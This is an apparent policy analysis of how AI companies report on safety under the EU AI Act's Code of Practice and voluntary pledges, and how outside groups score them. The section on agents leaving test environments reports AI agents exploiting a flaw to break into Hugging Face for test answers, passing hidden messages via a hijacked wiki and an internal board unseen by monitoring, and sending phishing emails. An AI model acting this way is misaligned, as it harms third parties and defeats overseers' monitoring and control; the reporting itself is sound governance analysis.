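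The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies do not have to report near misses separately. A near miss can be a reason to update the Model Report, and a company's report on an incident mentions any pattern of near misses that may be connected to it. Hopkins advised refineries to count these earlier and more frequent events, but the AI Office cannot calculate how often they occur from such limited reporting.

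### Model documentation and copyright

Providers of less capable models have fewer reports to write. Under the transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), companies keep documentation for each model and can use the Model Documentation Form to do so. The form covers items such as the model's size, licence, training data, computing power and energy use, and marks whether each is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. Those companies receive their part without having to ask, while the AI Office and national authorities have to request theirs.

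The form comes closer than any other part of the Code to allowing comparisons between models. If the AI Office collected the forms for twenty models, it could compare their energy use but not their risks.

The copyright chapter does not commit companies to report to the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies promise to have a copyright policy and follow it, to collect only content they can lawfully access, and to respect machine-readable opt-outs when they gather text and images from the web. They also promise to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works and to name a contact person for complaints from rightsholders. The chapter encourages but does not require them to publish a summary of the policy. They do not promise to count the complaints they receive or to report how many they upheld.

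Rightsholders get more from the summary of training content that the Act itself requires. According to Slaughter and May, the company must publish the summary on its website and everywhere it distributes the model by the time the model enters the EU market.

### The Signatory Taskforce

Companies discuss how to interpret the Code in the Signatory Taskforce, which the signatories set up and the AI Office chairs. The European Commission describes the taskforce's purpose as the coherent application of the Code, so it is more for agreeing on what measures mean than for checking compliance. In July 2026 it held a session on post-market monitoring under Measure 3.5, which covers how companies learn about a model's risks after its release.

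Measure 3.5 is a good candidate for such a discussion because much of it is vague. Companies choose from examples such as collecting user feedback, paying people who find flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. They also promise to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models. One company might consider two evaluators adequate and another fifteen. The access includes the version with the fewest safeguards and the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Evaluators can publish their findings even if the company objects, and the company's disclosure rules normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

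If the Taskforce agreed on a minimum number of evaluators, it would in effect create an indicator with a target. The signatories would have a strong say in setting the number, which makes a low one more likely, but they would also find it harder to complain about later.

### What the AI Office can demand

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office had to rely on what companies chose to send. It can now request documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, and require companies to correct problems or reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). In serious cases, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies that build products on a model can file complaints about its provider, and a well-supported complaint can give the AI Office grounds to open an inquiry.

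The Act caps fines at €15 million for companies with a worldwide annual turnover of up to €500 million, and at 3 per cent of turnover for larger ones. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can impose these fines for breaking the underlying rules, and also for ignoring a request for information or giving an incomplete or misleading answer. Because a false answer is a separate offence, even a company with something to hide has a reason to answer honestly.

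The first requests went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler. Mondaq gives 29 August as the date and divides them into two sets:

- The first set, on safety and security, covered how providers protect their models, how independent outsiders evaluate them, and how providers monitor them after release. Developers of some of the world's most advanced models were among the recipients.
- The second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. They had to provide the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

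The second set shows why even a simple count can be useful. Anyone can check whether a company has published its summary, and the AI Office apparently used this to decide whom to write to. On safety, it had to ask open questions. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that one topic was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. If every recipient got the same questions, the answers may be easier to compare than the Model Reports.

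The AI Office also needs enough people to read the replies to its requests. Before its enforcement powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. With perhaps a dozen companies filing reports, that is a little over three people per company, who also write guidance and test models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which considered the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

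### When agents left their test environments

The biggest test of these rules so far began a few weeks before the AI Office got its powers. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that an agent used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet from its test environment, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July.

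Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had accessed other organisations' systems. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, and the models got in through weak passwords or unprotected entry points. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

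In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over an abandoned German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company has since sent the Commission an incident report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and have to be precise about the measures a company plans to take. He would not say when the report arrived.

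That date is the most basic fact needed to judge whether OpenAI met its reporting duty. Nobody has shown that the wiki caused measurable harm, and if it was not a serious cybersecurity breach either, none of the timetable's deadlines clearly applies to it.

OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, named after the software platform RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, 2026). The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. According to the article, the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

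The duty also relies on companies noticing what their models do. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents built a shared message board inside the company's systems. OpenAI's monitoring missed it, and staff found it only about two months later, after an unrelated outage (Küsters, *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*). Outside testers may notice more quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute ran cyber tests between 25 and 28 July, and agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented identities and sent phishing emails to get malicious code into a real open-source project (Wright, *AI Round-Up*, 2026). The institute contained the incident within about an hour. If this counts as a serious incident in the EU, Anthropic would have to report it, even though the institute ran the test.

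### Does the Act cover testing?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model enters the market. Küsters argues that the attack on Hugging Face therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He also reads the incident-reporting duty in Article 55 as applying only to models already on the market. He considers this gap structural because companies run their most demanding capability tests before release.

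In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the same incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

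This reading is sensible, because the exemption lets companies experiment without paperwork and a break-in at another company is no longer an experiment. But the Commission still has to find support for it in the text. Hardwareluxx points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, which describes a planned pilot better than an escape.

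The Commission has other arguments. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that the agent ran on two OpenAI models. OpenAI said the one mainly responsible was never released, but if the other was already on the market, the exemption may not protect the company. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg, for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The question would then be whether a company should have foreseen the incident, rather than whether it reported it.

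The Code is broader than the Act on this point. Signatories commit to tracking and reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the chapter includes development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so they appear to have promised to report escapes during testing whatever Article 2(8) means. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act. If a court decided that the Act does not cover pre-release testing, the promise would remain, but only concern for their reputations would hold the companies to it.

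In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests about the incidents. According to Constantin, Euronews reported that the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise the office, held a special meeting on 9 October about the European Commission's concerns over incidents in which developers lost control of their models.

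On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies as early as December, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission had asked them whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU, which matters for the argument about the EU market. A spokesperson said that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the rules.

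The July incidents happened after the Act's duties began to apply but before the Commission could fine companies for breaching them, which gives the companies another point to contest. A court ruling could take years. Küsters suggests a quicker remedy for future cases, in which the Commission would clarify, either in guidance or in the Code itself, how companies should report serious incidents from pre-release tests. The Code's next review would be an obvious time to do so.

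## Reporting under pledges that no regulator enforces

OpenAI and Anthropic signed a code that the AI Office supervises, but nobody is responsible for checking most of the other safety pledges AI companies have made since 2023. More therefore depends on the dates, numbers and reporting channels in those pledges. The table compares five arrangements. The last, which gives the US government early access to new models, is voluntary on paper.

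| Pledge | Date | Quantity | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | None | The public, through reports on new models; other companies and governments, through a forum |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Safety framework due by the next summit, in February 2025 | Thresholds that each company sets | The public, with more detail for home governments and other trusted parties |
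| Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | Every 12 months | None | The OECD, which publishes each report in full |
| New Delhi commitments, 2026 | Usage statistics due by the next summit, in 2027 | None | The public, with progress reports through the Hiroshima framework |
| US pre-release access, 2026 | Up to 30 days before release | Not public | The US government |

### Eight promises without a date

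The companies that signed the White House commitments promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated content, publish reports on their models, research risks to society, and use AI on society's greatest challenges. None of these promises has a deadline or a numerical target. The companies set no fixed end date and intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force.

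Two of the promises include a reporting channel. Companies were to share information through a forum or similar mechanism, and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The promise of public reports is the most specific. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* derives 30 yes-or-no questions from the wording of the commitments. Seven come from this promise, because it lists what a report should contain, and only three come from the promise to protect model weights. A company could fully keep the seven promises other than public reporting without publishing anything about them.

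The promises also covered only some models. In July 2023, they applied to models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When eight more companies signed in September, the wording changed to models more powerful than the company's own best. A company that releases a strong model just behind a competitor's has therefore promised a report on it only under the September wording, and only if the model beats the company's own previous best. Calculating the share of promised reports that companies published requires first deciding which models count.

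The same paper recommends that companies publish a report six months after signing, listing what they did for each promise. For the first seven signatories, the report would have been due in January 2024. The paper also recommends fitting promises to each company's business, since some signatories mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

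Each Seoul signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Anyone could check whether a company had published its framework by the deadline.

Such a threshold is an indicator that a company sets for itself. Suppose a company worries that its model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. It writes 200 questions about the laboratory work, and specialists answer 60 per cent of them correctly on average. The company decides that a model scoring 60 per cent or more has crossed the threshold. Its next model scores 52 per cent, so the company can release it with the usual safeguards and report a margin of eight percentage points. If the model after that scores 63 per cent, the company has to add the safeguards listed in its framework. It has promised not to release the model if it cannot bring the risk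 back below the threshold.

The company in this example chose which danger to test for, which test to use, what threshold to set and who ran the test. It also has a commercial reason to want its model to score below the threshold, whereas a company with an ordinary performance target wants a high score. It can therefore avoid new safeguards by setting the threshold too high or by making little effort to draw out what the model can do.

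The commitments offer some protection against this. In the text reproduced in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), from AGORA's online collection of AI policy documents, companies promise to explain how they chose their thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and take input from outsiders, including home governments "as appropriate". The text also says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons, so a reader who compares two versions of a framework can at least see when a threshold has moved.

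However, the text does not list the risks that need a threshold. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic's February 2026 policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. A company can still argue that it has kept its promise by setting thresholds for other risks.

A threshold can refer to a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, safeguards or how people will use the model. Companies mostly choose abilities, at least for biological risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). The Forum, an association of leading developers, considers ability thresholds less direct than risk thresholds, but easier to test and a better proxy for risk than computing power. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, separates the threshold from the promise to stop deployment if safeguards are not ready in time. The distinction is useful because a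 framework can define a threshold precisely but be vague about what happens when a model crosses it.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7's code of conduct has no indicators either, but it does have a reporting system. In March 2024 the G7 committed to developing a way to monitor how companies apply the code, and asked the OECD to help. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to the Hiroshima AI Process, describes the original version as 39 questions in seven sections, covering risk evaluation, security, transparency, governance, the labelling of AI content, safety research and the wider benefits of AI. Organisations answered in their own words and at any length.

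Any organisation that develops or deploys advanced AI can file a report, as long as its country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. This rule left out organisations from 13 countries whose governments support the Hiroshima Process, among them Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation to file at least once every 12 months, answer every question and attest that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. Before publication, the OECD checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but it does not check whether the answers are true.

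The OECD lists organisations that file under a "HAIP Brand", with their logos and reports, but does not endorse or certify them. It can remove an organisation that stops filing, ignores a request for more information or turns out to have behaved differently from what it reported. Removal is more of a sanction than anything in the White House or Seoul commitments. But since the OECD does not verify the reports, an employee, a customer or a journalist would probably have to discover the discrepancy.

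### What the first round produced

Nineteen organisations filed between February and April 2025, and the total had reached 24 by late November. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, put the first-year total at 25 at the launch of the next version in May 2026 (Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*). The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page also gives 25 and says the OECD analysed all of them in 2025, but the abstract of that analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, puts the number at 20.

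A few small organisations took part. Of the 24 filers that Bogen and colleagues examined, 18 had at least 250 employees, three had 50 to 249, and three had fewer than ten. Nine of the 24 were Japanese and seven were American. The smaller developers often wrote in detail about testing, which they knew well, but had little to report on governance. Some used the report partly as advertising.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that larger technology companies concentrated on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways to evaluate them, while smaller organisations worried more about their own sector. Developers of highly capable models used thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical marks such as watermarks. Several organisations found that writing the report helped their technical,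 legal and executive teams work together.

These findings summarise self-reports from 20 organisations that volunteered to take part. A single round of reports cannot show change over time, so it does not support the statement in OECD (2025) that many organisations were developing "increasingly sophisticated" methods.

Bogen and colleagues found few numbers in the reports. Organisations described their safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. This was partly because many of the questionnaire's questions took the form "Does your organization do X?". The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and some covered a whole company while others also discussed particular models. Large companies that had already published a lot often linked to that material instead of answering, so their reports were sometimes the shortest.

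The OECD wanted the reports to be comparable, but the organisations strongly objected to any ranking. They argued that a ranking could penalise companies for honesty and discourage others from filing. They have a point, because a company that admits a failed test would rank below one that keeps quiet. But without a ranking or common figures, a company with excellent safeguards gains little by reporting them.

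### Version 2.0 and smaller organisations

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It has 31 main questions, many with tick-box answers, and asks organisations to state whether they develop models, develop applications or deploy AI. Masaki said the changes were meant to encourage smaller firms with fewer resources. The OECD estimates that the questionnaire takes about three to four hours to complete.

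The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* adapts to an organisation's role much more than to its size. Symbols show who should answer each question. Nine of the 31 questions are not recommended for organisations that only deploy AI, which leaves them 22. A model developer has 30, whatever its size. Organisations can state their size, but this is optional and does not reduce the number of questions.

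Some fields in the OECD's reporting form help smaller firms. An organisation can state that its suppliers handle a security task under contract, and one without formal risk thresholds can describe how it makes decisions instead. Organisations can also choose to estimate the staff time and money that compliance takes. If enough of them did, the OECD could calculate how much heavier the burden is for small firms, which is usually guesswork.

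The boxes also make the answers easier to count. If 30 of 50 organisations tick "bug bounty", the OECD can report 60 per cent without reading any written answers. But a company that once paid an outsider $100 for finding a flaw ticks the same box as one with a permanent programme. The question on testing includes a box for isolating test environments from outside networks. Anthropic could have ticked it in good faith before it discovered that some of its test environments were connected to the internet.

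Most questions also have a "metrics used" field, where an organisation names its measures but does not have to give the results. It could write "share of attacks that bypass our safeguards" without saying whether that share is 1 or 40 per cent. If the OECD added a field for the value, the answers would be close to indicators.

More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new version at its release, according to OECD (2026). They include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI, along with many small French firms, the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google, which both filed in the first round, are not on the list, though they can still file. The next analysis was to include reports that arrived by 1 September 2026.

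### Two promises from New Delhi

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and India's Sarvam AI made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish statistics on how people use AI, based on anonymised data, and to improve how they test their models in under-represented languages and cultures.

The deadline for the promise on statistics is the next summit, which Switzerland plans to host in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) reports that companies are likely to disclose their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework. The OECD has already added a question on usage statistics and a box for multilingual testing to version 2.0 of that framework. The companies committed only to "a subset" of languages, without specifying a number, so covering two might satisfy the pledge.

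Neither promise deals with severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, said participants had discussed many such risks in the corridors but these "didn't make it to the official outcome" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The statistics could still matter for safety, for example if they showed how quickly companies were handing important decisions to AI, but the companies promised them mainly as evidence about jobs and the economy.

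### Telling the government or telling the public

The Seoul signatories promised to be open with the public except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to its benefit. They also agreed to share the withheld details with trusted parties, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". For example, a company might publicly report that it tested whether a model could help with biological weapons, but share the test questions and answers only with its government.

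The US government has since gone much further. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

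Access to a model gives officials better evidence than a company's report on it, because they can run their own tests and don't have to trust the company's. But the Trump administration was declining to release information about its AI testing framework, The Information reported in November 2026 (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore cannot tell which tests officials run, which results would worry them, or whether a company could refuse access without consequences.

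The EU also keeps most of its reports confidential, but its public Code sets out what a Model Report must contain and when it is due. The US government could publish its own reporting requirements and deadlines without helping an attacker. It could also publish how many models it had tested and for how many days, although with so few developers, even these counts might reveal whose model had caused concern.

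Companies can also choose to report to the public. In September 2026, after the escapes from its test environments, OpenAI promised to publish reports on incidents such as unauthorised actions by its models. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026) reports that the promise covers every stage from development to deployment and includes incidents that harmed no one. It is therefore broader than the Code's duty to report serious incidents. But OpenAI decides what to publish and when. At least two of the first six cases dated from May, so the public learned of them after about four months, far longer than the Code allows for a first report on a serious incident.

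### What holds a company to its pledge

The main pressure is reputation, which works best when outsiders can see a lapse. A company without a safety framework on the day of the French summit had plainly missed its deadline, but an empty phrase in a Hiroshima report attracts little attention. About half of the 110 people who answered a survey by Bogen and colleagues had heard of the Hiroshima framework but did not know its details. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and AI mailing lists, so the general public presumably knows much less. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations in the task force that helped develop the framework filed a report, which suggests that the reputational benefit is small even for insiders.

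Customers can apply more pressure. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large buyers could count a good report in a supplier's favour. A buyer can also write a promise into a contract and sue if the supplier breaks it, though the contract protects only that buyer. A small developer might welcome buyers using Hiroshima reports in procurement if it could send every customer the same report instead of filling in a new questionnaire each time.

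Consumer protection law applies even without a contract. To treat a false safety promise as deceptive, the US Federal Trade Commission has to show that the promise was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. This is hard if a company has only promised to take safety seriously, and much easier if it has claimed to re-test every model every six months. Including an indicator makes a pledge easier to enforce, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave it out. This may partly explain why the Hiroshima reports contain so few numbers.

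The White House commitments survived the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI, mainly because no government body enforced them and so there was nothing to repeal. Legislators can also turn a pledge into law, as California did with its 2025 Act, which requires large developers to publish a framework much like the one companies promised in Seoul. But if a statute lets each company choose its own thresholds, the regulator can enforce only those, and a company that sets them too high still complies with the law.

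## How far companies keep their commitments, by outside scoring

Unlike regulators, who can enforce only what a law contains, researchers can grade a company on anything they can find evidence for. Several groups now score AI developers, some against the companies' own promises and others against what the graders think a careful developer should do. When a pledge has no performance indicators, these scores are the closest substitute. Nearly all of them rely heavily on documents the companies wrote, so much of the debate about them is over how much such documents can prove.

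### From a promise to a score

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most detailed test of the 2023 promises. It scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, using only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The researchers collected each company's main documents, ran a standard query for every company and question through Perplexity, an AI search engine, and checked the pages it returned. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on 363, about 76 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

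One commitment asks companies to set up bounties, contests or prizes for outsiders who report weaknesses, and to include AI systems in any bug bounty programme they already run. The researchers scored each half as a separate question. Microsoft met both and scored 100 per cent. Google received credit only for including AI in its existing programme, so it scored 50 per cent. Salesforce publicly counted its bug bounty programme towards the commitment but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems, and scored zero.

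Three companies got both points, five got one and eight got none, for a total of 11 out of 32 points (34.4 per cent). The researchers found this surprising because a company that pays for reports of flaws has good reason to advertise it.

Across all 30 questions, the average company scored 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 yes answers (83.3 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent) and Google (76.7 per cent). Apple had four yes answers (13.3 per cent), but it signed only in July 2024, less than six months before the cut-off date. Every company had published what its model can do, which also helps to market the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

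Companies scored worst on protecting their model weights. The average score for this promise is 17 per cent in the abstract but 22.9 per cent in the results section. Palantir accounts for the difference. The researchers list it among eleven companies with no points, but it has all three points in their score table. With only 16 companies, one company's score can move the average for a promise by six percentage points.

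The researchers also scored promises that do not apply to a company inconsistently. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for watermarking them, which helped raise the average for that promise to 92.2 per cent. Among the eight companies that do make audio or images, the average was 83.9 per cent. Yet companies that mostly do not develop models could still get zero for protecting model weights. It would have been better to leave out questions that do not apply.

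### Why unpublished work counts as undone

A score of 0 means that the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence, so a company that protects its model weights well but never discloses this gets the same score as one that leaves them unprotected. This looks unfair, because only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. Companies also have a decent reason not to describe their security in detail, since doing so would help a thief.

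The researchers defend the rule by noting that the companies made their promises publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. They add that companies control their own scores, because they ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses, which cover some companies much more closely than others. They also argue that it must be possible to reveal something about the security of model weights without helping thieves, since each of the three questions on that subject was met by at least one company.

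These are good reasons for the rule, but the rule changes what the score measures. Suppose a company has 16 yes answers out of 30, the average. If it did the other 14 things without disclosing them, it may have kept its promises in full. If it did none of them, it has kept about half. A grader could report this range, 53 to 100 per cent, instead of a single number. The true figure could be below 53 per cent, because the researchers accepted what companies wrote about themselves. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

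An earlier check suggests that secrecy explains only part of the gap. A year after the first promises, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. Her findings largely matched the later scores. She found clear progress on testing and watermarking, but less evidence of sharing information and rewarding reports of flaws. The companies could have told her about unpublished work, but apparently they had little to add.

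### Whether signing the EU Code improved documentation

Some large developers signed the Code and others did not, so researchers can compare the two groups, which they could not do with the White House promises. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) at Bundesdruckerei, the German federal printing company, made this comparison in *MÖVE* as part of a guide for public authorities choosing an AI model. They scored 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points, for a maximum of 42. They took 20 of the questions from the Code's transparency chapter and its Model Documentation Form. The last was whether the provider had signed the Code.

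The 18 models from signatories averaged 27.6 points and the 21 others averaged 26.3, but one question gives providers two points for having signed. Without that question, signatories average 25.6 out of 40 and non-signatories still average 26.3, so the signatories' documentation was, if anything, slightly worse.

| Subject of the documentation | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
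| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing power and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

Signatories had a clear lead only on use and deployment, which covers information such as intended uses and acceptable use policies. This information mainly helps companies that build on a model. Dalerci and colleagues doubt that the Code caused the lead. The four signatories in the sample (Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI) sell access to models and need usage rules for their customers anyway. Many of the other providers release their weights publicly, which automatically reveals a lot about a model's architecture.

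The comparison has other limits. Google alone supplied several of the 18 models, so it compares only four companies with nine. Anthropic and Amazon, which both signed, are missing. Many of the models, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, came out in 2024, before the Code existed. The researchers collected their evidence between March and May 2026, before the Commission could fine anybody.

More importantly, the signatories did not promise to publish most of this information. A signatory could have a completed form ready for the AI Office and still score badly. The study therefore shows that signing did not make companies noticeably more open with the public, but it cannot show whether they are ready for a request from the AI Office.

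The scoring was also less certain than a total out of 42 suggests, and a lead of 1.3 points is small next to the disagreement between the human and AI scorers. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026), a shorter paper by the same team, reports that one researcher did most of the manual scoring and a colleague checked a subset. An AI agent that scored the same sources disagreed on 27.4 per cent of the items, which fell to 16.2 per cent after the team corrected scores and wrote clearer rules. The team warns that this rate measures consistency, not accuracy.

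### Indexes and framework grades

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, rather than on whether they kept a particular pledge. The indicators cover the resources used to build a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model itself, and what happens after its release. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

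Wan and colleagues also found that signatories of the EU Code scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they gave more information about how people may use their models. They worked independently of the German study, using different questions and a sample that included Anthropic and Amazon.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) rightly urges caution about the drop, because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added new companies. Still, some of the decline is real. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs published how much energy it had used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

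The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than disclosure. Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to 3 June 2026, including press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then gave letter grades in up to six domains, such as risk assessment and governance, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade for existential safety, which means preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was a D+.

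A narrower approach is to grade only the safety frameworks that companies publish. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed seven criteria with 21 indicators and grades from A to F, but did not grade any company. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for every score. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

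Even if no AI developer can yet meet the standards of a nuclear plant, companies could score much higher by copying one another. The SaferAI researchers calculated that a company matching the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where such a company would score 75 per cent against a median of 20. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, a practice they could adopt from other industries without new science.

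### Whether the rankings agree

The table shows the companies that allow a comparison. Only the first four were scored by both the White House study and the Future of Life Institute.

| Company | White House promises | AI Safety Index, out of 4.3 | Transparency Index, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | Middle group, average 36 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | Middle group, average 36 |
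| Google | 77% | 2.01 | Middle group, average 36 |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | Middle group, average 36 |
| IBM | 53% | Not scored | 95 |
| xAI | Not scored | 0.65 | 14 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 0.33 | Bottom group, average 15 |

Both scorings put the first four companies in nearly the same order, with only OpenAI and Anthropic changing places. The Transparency Index has Anthropic and Google ahead of OpenAI, and OpenAI ahead of Meta. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random ranking would match this closely one time in six. Four companies can finish in 24 different orders, and four of those either match any given order or differ from it by one swap of neighbours.

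The assessments also share people and material. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, although its own panel did the grading. It is therefore unsurprising that both ranked Anthropic's framework first. Their marks differed much more than their rankings, with SaferAI giving the framework 34 per cent and the panel giving it a B-. The panel graded a later version, but most of the gap probably comes from how strict each scale is. Either mark is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the same graders would mark other frameworks.

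The two scorings disagree most clearly on IBM. It leads the Transparency Index by a wide margin but placed no higher than seventh on the White House commitments, behind all six members of the Frontier Model Forum. On those commitments, IBM scored 86 per cent for public reporting, above OpenAI's 71, but zero for testing its models for dangers, protecting model weights and rewarding reports of flaws. The Transparency Index gives these three areas much less weight, so a company can score well on it by being open about matters such as data and energy use, while offering no public evidence that it looks for dangerous abilities.

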